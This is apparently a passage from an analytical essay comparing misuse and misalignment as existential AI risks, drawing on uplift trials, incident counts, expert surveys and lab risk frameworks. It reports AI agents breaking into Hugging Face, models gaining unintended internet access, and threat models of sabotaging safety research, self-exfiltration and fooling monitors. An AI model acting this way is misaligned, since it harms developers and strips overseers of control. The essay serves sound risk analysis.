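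This study is less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial, because only some participants were randomly assigned to their condition and everyone knew whether they had AI. But the effect is large, and those weaknesses probably don't explain all of it. The most likely reason the two studies' results differ is that answering a question about a procedure is much easier than carrying it out, since a novice can copy a correct instruction from a screen and still contaminate the sample.

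AI models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them, so the novices weren't using the models' full abilities. The models could therefore help people more as people learned to use them better, even if the models didn't improve.

### People who already have training

Novices may be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post, argues that help from LLMs for experts matters more for existential risk than help for novices and will become dangerous sooner. This is plausible because someone who already has a laboratory and most of the skills might need help with only a few steps.

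In April 2026 Anthropic tested this with biologists who had doctorates but no experience of weapons research. They had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked it for 18 possible errors, each of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used an older model. The Mythos group also did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet, though that is a very small comparison group.

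Nobody wrote a procedure that would have worked. Even the best had two fatal errors, so averages of 4.3 and 6.6 both mean failure for someone who follows the procedure as written. But fewer errors still help someone who can find and correct them. Anthropic also had the AI write five procedures by itself, and these averaged 4.0 errors, so the biologists added no obvious value. Five attempts are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that the human contribution may already be small, at least in writing the procedure.

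In September 2026, Anthropic asked experts to rate how much Claude Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved them meaningful time. Anthropic treats the model as possibly able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known biological or chemical weapons. It doesn't think the model can replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. Given its safeguards, Anthropic calls the remaining catastrophic risk low but not negligible.

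These ratings are opinions and don't measure uplift, because there was no comparison group working without AI. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* says that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in such evaluations and that Anthropic asked no outside party to check its conclusions. Both criticisms are fair, especially since Anthropic was judging its own product.

In a November 2026 trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten novices used a new model called Beam to plan the reconstruction of a virus, and ten used an existing model, Kimi K3. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't support this because it had no group working without AI. If both models had helped a great deal, the two groups might still have performed similarly.

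Even the good trials may not predict what would happen outside them. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that we don't yet know whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real effects. Unlike the participants, a determined attacker could spend years on the problem, but would have to obtain the equipment and materials that Hong and colleagues provided.

### From laboratory skill to an outbreak

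Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, tried to connect the laboratory results to the risk of a disaster. They surveyed 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before Hong and colleagues announced their results. The median respondent expected 27% of the novices with AI to finish, about five times the true figure. The virologists overestimated the most.

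The respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after they learned the results. When they imagined a future trial where AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median rose to 0.7%. They evidently expected danger to increase less than skill, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

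These estimates are very uncertain. The middle half of the original forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The estimates also include accidental laboratory leaks, which are not misuse.

An outbreak that killed 100,000 people would leave 99.999% of humanity alive. Parry and colleagues didn't ask about a disease that could cause extinction, and multiplying their figure wouldn't give the probability of one, because killing everyone is a very different task from killing 100,000 people.

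### The strike on Minab

Some of the worst recorded harm involving AI came from a use that a government had authorised. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing at least 123 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths in total and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

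Bloomberg reported that Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, had recommended the site. Maven combines satellite images, drone data and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) says that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran and that the Pentagon made it a permanent programme in March.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public account of the causes comes from officials talking to journalists. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter that relies on Bloomberg's reporting, lists flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) adds that people ignored warnings.

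Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part Claude had played in the strike, if any. Amodei said a human makes the final decision. The retired general David Petraeus believes a human made it in this case, but the inquiry's findings on AI's role have not been published.

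The strike most resembles an accident caused by out-of-date information. On these accounts, the military meant to hit the site but not to kill schoolchildren, so the deaths don't count as misuse. Nobody has published evidence that Maven pursued an aim its operators hadn't given it, so there is no sign of misalignment either. The strike also has a structural side, because the military was relying on a machine for work that used to take analysts hours, after cutting the office responsible for protecting civilians.

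Sceptics could reasonably call all of this human failure, but it doesn't support step 5, which is about people who intend harm. It also shows the limits of having a human make the final decision. An officer who approves a target based on old images is formally in charge, but may have no better information than the machine. The same weakness would matter far more if a government relied on AI to warn it of a nuclear attack.

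### Why counting cases cannot settle the question

Counting recorded cases may not be a sound way to compare the two dangers. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related abuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware. METR's collection of incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions contains 44.

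The ratio of about 19 to 1 is meaningless because Anthropic and METR counted different things. Anthropic counted accounts that broke its rules, whether or not they hurt anyone, and one account might represent a single failed attempt or a hundred thefts. METR counted documented incidents. A fair comparison would use one definition of an incident for both kinds of case, and would record separately whether a person intended the harm and whether the AI did something nobody had asked for. Without those separate records, mixed cases like the Hugging Face breach would have to be counted as only one kind.

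Companies also look harder for some problems than for others. Anthropic has a team that searches for abusive customers, and a victim of theft has good reason to report it. When an AI system misbehaves inside the company that built it, there may be no victim to report it. And OpenAI was running its hacking tests without its usual monitoring when its agents attacked Hugging Face. But companies also miss human misuse. People can download some models and run them on their own computers, and no company can ban those users. Anthropic also says that the cases in its 2026 report are its most notable ones rather than typical misuse, so we can't tell from them how common each type is.

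Even a perfect count would measure the wrong thing. Existential risk depends on how many incidents occur and on the chance that any one of them becomes an existential catastrophe. If $N$ is the number of incidents in a year and $p$ is that chance, and $p$ is very small, the risk for the year is roughly

$$N \times p$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there are 100,000 cases of misuse, each with a one in a billion chance of ending in existential catastrophe, and 100 cases of misalignment, each with a one in 100,000 chance. Misuse would be a thousand times as common, but misalignment would carry ten times the yearly risk, one in 1,000 compared with one in 10,000. Different invented numbers would make misuse the greater danger. The records provide some evidence of how many cases occur, but almost none of how likely each case is to end in existential catastrophe.

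The fact that no catastrophe has happened doesn't help much either. Suppose each of Anthropic's 832 banned accounts had the same independent chance $p$ of causing one. The largest $p$ that would still leave a 5% probability of seeing none is given by

$$(1-p)^{832} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 0.0036$$

or about one in 280. The true chance is surely far lower, but we know that from what the account holders were doing, not from how many of them there were. Somebody writing malware to steal credit card numbers is not one unlucky step away from ending civilisation. A person trying to engineer a disease might be much closer, and would add just one case to the list.

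## Measured progress, forecasts and expert surveys

In step 3 of their argument, the sceptics predict that AI could gain a means of taking control only through a radical scientific breakthrough. Yann LeCun is the best-known scientist with a similar view. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI.

### What LeCun thinks is missing

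In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports that LeCun considers language models useful and good at handling sequences of symbols, but thinks they will never get us to real intelligence. He argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

He thinks they lack a world model, an internal model that lets a person or machine try out an action before taking it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, traces the idea to early psychology. In 1948 Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked, so they must have learned more than a list of turns.

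In slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) pointed out that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and that any house cat can plan complex actions. He wrote that AI lacked, among other things, common sense, memory, reasoning and the ability to break a large plan into smaller ones. He has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which builds world models and has reportedly raised $1 billion. He therefore has a commercial interest in language models being a dead end, just as Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in language models succeeding.

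Other researchers agree with part of this. *World Models* (2026) reports that language models generally keep no lasting representation of the state of the world, have limited ability to reason about causes and struggle with long plans. But researchers have found evidence both for and against world models inside language models. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) argues that LeCun and those who rely on making models bigger have both misidentified the bottleneck. On this view, AI mainly needs a layer on top of the model that determines where to look, what counts as evidence and when to stop. Engineers might be able to add that layer to existing models without inventing a new kind of model.

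LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI taking over the world was science fiction and that today's AI was not smart enough to control humanity. A Korean report, *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"* (Park, 2026), adds that he said AI merely reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. That exception makes his position less helpful to step 3 than it first appears, because software development is a large part of building AI.

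He also said that AI will improve gradually in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule humanity. Gradual improvement is a good reason to expect some warning. But AI could also acquire dangerous abilities gradually, without any single breakthrough.

### Learning from the prompt

The University of Bath (2024) announced that language models posed no existential threat to humanity, because they could not learn independently or acquire new skills. The announcement was about *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, a study by Lu and colleagues at Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt.

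The study responded to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Perhaps a dangerous ability could appear in the same way.

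Lu and colleagues suspected that models performed well largely because of how they were prompted. Researchers often put a few worked examples before the question, and the model picks up the pattern, which is called in-context learning. The team tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Without worked examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing, except on two tasks that depended on memory or grammar. The team concluded that in-context learning, memory and skill with language could explain what the models did.

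The university went much further. It described the models as "inherently controllable, predictable and safe", said they were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills, and named fake news and fraud as the real concerns. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, one of the researchers, dismissed the fear that a model would do something "completely unexpected, innovative and potentially dangerous". Iryna Gurevych, who led the team, was more careful and said the results did not mean AI was no threat at all.

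The safety claim didn't follow from the experiments even in 2024, because an AI system that can learn a useful technique from its prompt can also learn a harmful one. OpenAI's agents did this when they learned from one another's notes before the attack on Hugging Face, and the result was unexpected.

The experiments by Lu and colleagues also used older models. Developers now reward models during training for reaching correct answers through long chains of reasoning, which they had not done with the models tested. Berti and colleagues doubt that the findings still apply, noting that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. They also describe research that found a mechanism for abstract reasoning inside newer models. Some parts of the network turn words into abstract variables, others work out the pattern, and others turn the answer back into words. Four versions of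 GPT-2, which is older and smaller, had no robust form of this mechanism. This suggests that at least one kind of reasoning appears as developers train larger models on more data.

Researchers still disagree about whether such abilities appear suddenly. Some apparent jumps become smooth curves if the examiner gives partial credit. But partial credit can be misleading. A model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. This dispute matters less for step 3 than it seems to, because the improvement in addition came from making the model bigger, whether it was sudden or smooth.

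### Games without instructions and new mathematics

ARC-AGI-3 tests more directly whether AI can master something unfamiliar. Its small interactive games have no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

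That run used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, the same model scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Sceptics can fairly say that people supplied some of the ability behind the perfect score. But the lower scores are still a large improvement in eight months, and the 30-point gap between the OpenAI model's two scores shows how much engineers can gain by changing the software around a model.

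AI has also produced new mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic problem must grow exponentially with its size. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an unreleased Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. OpenAI also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about which approximations computers can find efficiently. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. These results make it hard to maintain that language models can only repeat what people already know.

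The best reason to discount these results is that progress may be much slower at skills that are harder to practise. A computer can check a mathematical proof or run a program to see whether it works, so developers can give a model millions of practice problems and reliably reward the right answers. They can't train a model this way to overthrow governments or hide from people for years. Hacking is more like mathematics, because a break-in either works or fails, and tests of hacking have shown similarly rapid progress.

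The length of the jobs that AI can finish is also growing faster. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete alone, measured by how long they take people, has been doubling about every four months. The earlier trend was a doubling every seven months. Over a year, the two rates multiply the length by

$$2^{12/7} \approx 3.3 \quad\text{and}\quad 2^{12/4} = 8$$

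In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Reaching tasks that take a full eight-hour working day requires about seven doublings, which would take four years at the old rate and a little over two at the new one.

### AI that does AI research

In expecting a long wait, Newport assumes that people will make the missing innovations at roughly the speed they always have. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

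This is a rough figure from a company with an interest in impressing people. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and as Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out, the company was then preparing to sell shares to the public. But even if the figure is exactly right, it doesn't imply that research had become dramatically faster. Suppose Claude did its 26% of the work instantly while people did the rest at their old speed. The work would then go faster by a factor of

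$$\frac{1}{1-0.26} \approx 1.35$$

If Claude's share rose to 90%, the factor would be 10, and at 99% it would be 100. Most of the acceleration would therefore come near the end, when AI took over the last jobs people were still doing. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with their share, or smaller, because many experiments have to wait for scarce computing power.

The mathematical results show that AI can have new ideas, so it might be able to invent whatever LeCun thinks is missing. But testing a new design for an AI system requires expensive experiments, while checking a proof by computer costs much less. AI's results in mathematics may therefore make it look closer to replacing AI researchers than it is.

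### Mistakes and machinery

Current models still make mistakes that a person wouldn't. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question, their average fell to 86%. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

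Small error rates add up over a long plan. If a plan has 100 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of success, the chance of completing it without a mistake is

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

or 13%. This makes AI look weaker than it is, because an agent can often notice a mistake and try again. Most of the actions in the attack on Hugging Face failed, and the agents got in anyway. Unreliability would be a much bigger obstacle to a secret plan, because one mistake that people noticed could end it.

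LeCun's criticism is strongest for physical work. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Models built for robots can do much better at a narrow job. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

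RAND thought an AI would need four things to cause extinction, including the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. That would mean mining, manufacturing and repairing all kinds of broken machines, often in places not set up for robots. These tasks demand far more of a robot than packing car parts does.

### What would count as a breakthrough

Step 3 is hard to test because sceptics rarely say in advance what counts as a "radical scientific breakthrough". If the training methods that produced today's reasoning models count, such breakthroughs have become fairly frequent, and the wait for the next one offers little protection. If those methods were ordinary engineering, it has taken AI from failing at unfamiliar games to winning them within a year, and perhaps it can supply the remaining abilities too.

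LeCun deserves credit for being more specific than most. He named reasoning and planning among the missing parts in 2024, and language models have since become much better at both without the new design he recommends. They have made less progress with the physical world. His list therefore looks partly wrong, but events have not refuted it. He might argue that the models use a clumsy substitute for reasoning that will stop improving.

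To show that step 3 is true, someone would have to identify an ability that taking control requires and that current methods can't produce. Nobody has done this convincingly. But rising test scores don't prove that current methods *can* produce every such ability. One expert surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) objected to extending trend lines into the future, saying that if trends were so reliable he would be very rich from the stock market. The objection is reasonable because progress could slow if computing power became too expensive, or if the missing abilities turned out to be unlike the ones developers know how to train.

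Still, sceptics originally gave the need for a breakthrough as a reason not to worry. With progress this fast, they would need good evidence that a breakthrough is necessary, and so far they have only a plausible theory.

### Amodei's warning

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks much of the danger could arrive without a breakthrough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) calls for companies to slow down and gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective".

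He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of computers controlled by whoever hijacked them. The damage might be hundreds of billions of dollars, and he expects the scale to grow after that if AI becomes more powerful without better safeguards.

Amodei's warning is more conditional than the headlines about it. He describes what a swarm could do if it was as misaligned as the July agents and much more capable, but doesn't predict that one will do it. His period runs from March to September 2027, so nobody can check it yet. Even if he is right, the damage he quantifies is smaller than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and Carlsmith thought people would quite likely recover control after damage on that scale. A botnet would also depend on computers whose owners could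 disconnect them, although disconnecting millions at once would be extremely disruptive.

LeCun thinks Amodei is "completely deluded". In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he blamed the recent incidents on badly designed test environments and said the agents had done exactly what people asked. He is right about the environments, but METR's account of the agents' instructions counts against his second claim.

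Critics also question Amodei's motives. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow down. A leading company might benefit if everyone slowed down together. But LeCun calls these warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable. The warnings could therefore help or hurt Anthropic, and speculating about motives is a poor substitute for checking whether agents are becoming more capable and better behaved.

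Amodei's other forecasts are also on the early side. In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he predicted AI as capable as all humans within two years. Outside forecasters expect something similar to take much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) said 2047, both assuming it happens this century.

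The panel answered in April and May, before the attack on Hugging Face and the mathematical discoveries of the autumn. The milestone also requires more than a takeover would. An AI system that was superb at hacking and persuasion but mediocre at accountancy would not meet it, but could still be extremely dangerous.

### What experts believe

Many AI researchers have agreed with something like step 3. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. However, someone could also answer "unlikely" because they expect current approaches to need a few additions, or while thinking that AI could become dangerous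 without being general.

Field asked 111 experts whether existing methods can produce AGI, which he defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Only 27% agreed that they can, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Evidently, many experts doubt that current methods are enough but still think the danger deserves attention.

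Field found two clusters of answers. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the risk. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

| Statement | Share of experts who agreed |
|---|---|
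| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals. | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly. | 35% |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. | 43% |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs. | 51% |

Field suspects that unfamiliarity explains much of the experts' scepticism. It may explain some, but his own experiment suggests that it doesn't explain most. Of the experts, 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, on which Carlsmith's argument relies, and those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers, and it may partly reflect that people already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. In the experiment, Field randomly assigned the experts short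 passages to read, including some that argued for taking the risk seriously, and their opinions hardly changed.

His sample is small and possibly unrepresentative. About 10% of the people he emailed responded, and those with strong opinions about AI safety may have been more likely to do so. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, which also supported his study.

A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 15% of those invited took part. When Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. They asked other participants for the probability that *human inability to control* future AI would cause the same outcome, and the median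 was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The inconsistency between the two groups' answers suggests that many researchers had no settled number in mind.

Opinions have also changed quickly. The same researchers gave 2047 as the median date by which machines would outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. Surveys from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to what researchers believe now, after the discoveries and break-ins of 2026.

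Well-known individuals disagree even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI that range from 0% (LeCun) through about 50% (Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). Grey and Segerie explain that no standard method exists for making these estimates. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is another such estimate. An average of them would mostly reflect who was asked.

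None of these surveys had experts compare the chance of existential catastrophe from misuse with the chance from misalignment, the comparison step 5 needs. Grace and colleagues came closest, by asking how much concern various scenarios deserved. More than half of the researchers thought that six of the scenarios warranted substantial or extreme concern. The six include misinformation and authoritarian control of populations, which both involve misuse. But somebody can be very concerned about misinformation without expecting it to cause an existential catastrophe.

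Field also asked experts to name the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One replied that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than an evil AI. Another complained that people blame rogue AI and overlook slow harms to society, such as rising inequality and the loss of a shared view of the world. A third named the belief that people can turn AI off if it behaves badly. Field published only a selection of the replies, so readers can't tell which of these views is most common.

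## How the distinction shapes risk assessment and rules

AI companies and governments have to decide which models to release and which incidents to report while experts still disagree about whether misuse or misalignment is the greater danger. Most treat the two dangers as separate problems and ask different questions about each.

### Assessing misuse

People who assess misuse start by choosing which kind of attacker to consider. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, describes two. One is a person with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The other is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities that wants to develop a new one. Such a team would normally have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists,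 so assessors ask whether the model could take the specialist's place.

The assessor then estimates uplift, which requires a baseline. For the well-funded team, Anthropic's baseline is a world in which people have only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline matters because small improvements can add up. If each of five new models made an attacker 20% more likely to succeed than the model before it, none would look alarming, but together they would multiply the chance of success by about 2.5.

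Finally, the assessor asks how well the safeguards hold. These include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), checks on who gets fuller access, payments to people who report ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. If $N$ people try to carry out an attack each year, AI raises each one's chance of success from $p_0$ to $p_1$, and a fraction $s$ of them get past the safeguards, the expected number of extra successful attacks is

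$$N \times (p_1 - p_0) \times s$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people a year attempt an attack, a tenth of them get past an AI model's safeguards, and the model's help raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. The model would then add 0.08 successful attacks a year, or about one every twelve years. If the safeguards stopped working, the same model would add 0.8 a year.

A broken safeguard can change a risk rating by itself. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers and retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

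### Assessing misalignment

There may be no attacker to study when the danger is misalignment, so assessors have to ask what the system could do unsupervised, what it tends to do, and how soon people would notice. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how Anthropic's August 2026 report combines these questions. For each type of misalignment, the risk is

$$P \times H \times U$$

where $P$ is the probability that the misalignment occurs, $H$ is the expected harm if it does, and $U$ is the fraction of that harm that people fail to prevent.

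To estimate $H$, Anthropic considers eight ways a model could do catastrophic damage. The model could sabotage safety research or put less effort into it. It could hide flaws in code or training data to help a future misaligned model. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running secretly inside the company, and it could undermine the work of other AI developers or the decisions of major governments.

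The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that many of these require "cartoonish" villainy. He thinks most of the harm around the Hugging Face breach was incidental, including the corruption of OpenAI's training process by agents that weren't trying to sabotage safety research. This is a good objection, because an assessor who looks only for deliberate sabotage could miss the kind of misalignment that has occurred.

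$P$ is harder to estimate, partly because Anthropic's definition covers hidden reasoning. A model that considered deceiving someone would count as misaligned if this could plausibly have influenced its output, even if the output looked harmless. Anthropic relies heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight undetected. If that is true, finding no evidence of a secret plan is good evidence that there isn't one. Mowshowitz points out, and Anthropic acknowledges, that many of Anthropic's other conclusions also fail if the claim is false.

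Its argument that people would notice in time has four steps. A misaligned model would probably make many attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, the monitoring would catch at least one, and people would then prevent the harm. Repetition helps a great deal. If monitoring had an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, the chance of catching at least one of twenty would be

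$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

or 88%. But attempts by copies of one model may not be independent, since a trick that fools the monitor once will probably fool it again. Catching an attempt also helps only if people respond to it properly, and OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after an alert in June. Anthropic has missed things too. Mowshowitz notes that its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that it noticed the three resulting break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records.

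In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that the company's policy had so far come into force mainly because of human misuse. They called the risk from its models' own misaligned actions "very low, but not fully negligible". Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

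Misalignment and known chemical and biological weapons therefore have the same rating, "low". They may not be equally dangerous, because "low" covers a range of probabilities and nobody has said how wide it is. Comparing these ratings therefore can't establish step 5 of the sceptics' argument, that existential risk comes mainly from misuse.

### Six ways of sorting the same risks

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sorts risks partly by who intends the harm. In *misuse*, a user tells the AI to do something harmful against the developer's wishes. In *misalignment*, the AI knowingly does something harmful that its developer didn't intend. In a *mistake*, the AI doesn't know that it is causing harm. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. The fourth category is *structural risks*, in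 which no single person or system is at fault.

This is close to the terminology of misuse, misalignment, accident and structural risk, but the requirement that misuse go against the developer's wishes leaves a gap. If the head of an AI company secretly trained its models to help him seize power, this would not count as misuse, because he is the developer, or as misalignment, because the models would be doing what he wanted. Anthropic's policy covers this case in its section on AI that can automate research, where it recommends controls on every employee, "up to and including the company's CEO".

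The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. That grouping makes sense if risks are sorted by where the fault lies, but an AI that invents a legal case and one that resists shutdown need very different remedies.

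OpenAI starts from what a model can do. Its *Preparedness Framework* tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in improving AI itself. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, when a model is highly capable in biology, OpenAI strengthens security and, if it releases the model, adds safeguards against misuse. When a model is highly capable at hacking, OpenAI takes the same measures and probably also adds safeguards against misalignment if it uses the model widely inside the company. This is sensible because a model that can hack for a criminal can also hack on its own.

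OpenAI's separate document for its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists the same four risks. Under the code, developers should also look for other risks to society. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

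California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

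| Scheme | Where misuse goes | Where unintended AI behaviour goes | Where structural risk goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Misuse | Misalignment, or mistakes | Its own category |
| International AI Safety Report | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Systemic risks |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Partly under automated research, which could upset the balance of power |
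| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity | Partly under cybersecurity and self-improvement | No category |
| EU code | Weapons, cyber offence, manipulation | Loss of control | None of the four named risks |
| SB 53 | Expert-level help with weapons | Unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, evading control | Not covered |

The last column is relevant to the sceptics' first step, that AI must take control to be an existential danger. Kilian (2024) argues in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* that putting AI into the core of social, political and economic life can create dangers that neither a system failure nor a malicious user explains. One such danger is gradual disempowerment, in which every AI system might obey its owner and no single incident would injure anyone. A company could therefore comply fully with SB 53 while contributing to gradual disempowerment.

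The schemes also differ in how large a catastrophe must be. The threshold in SB 53 is 50 people killed or seriously injured. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. Anthropic uses the term for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A low threshold is sensible for a law, since regulators want to hear about a problem long before it threatens everyone. But we could learn very little about existential risk from a count of catastrophic risks under SB 53.

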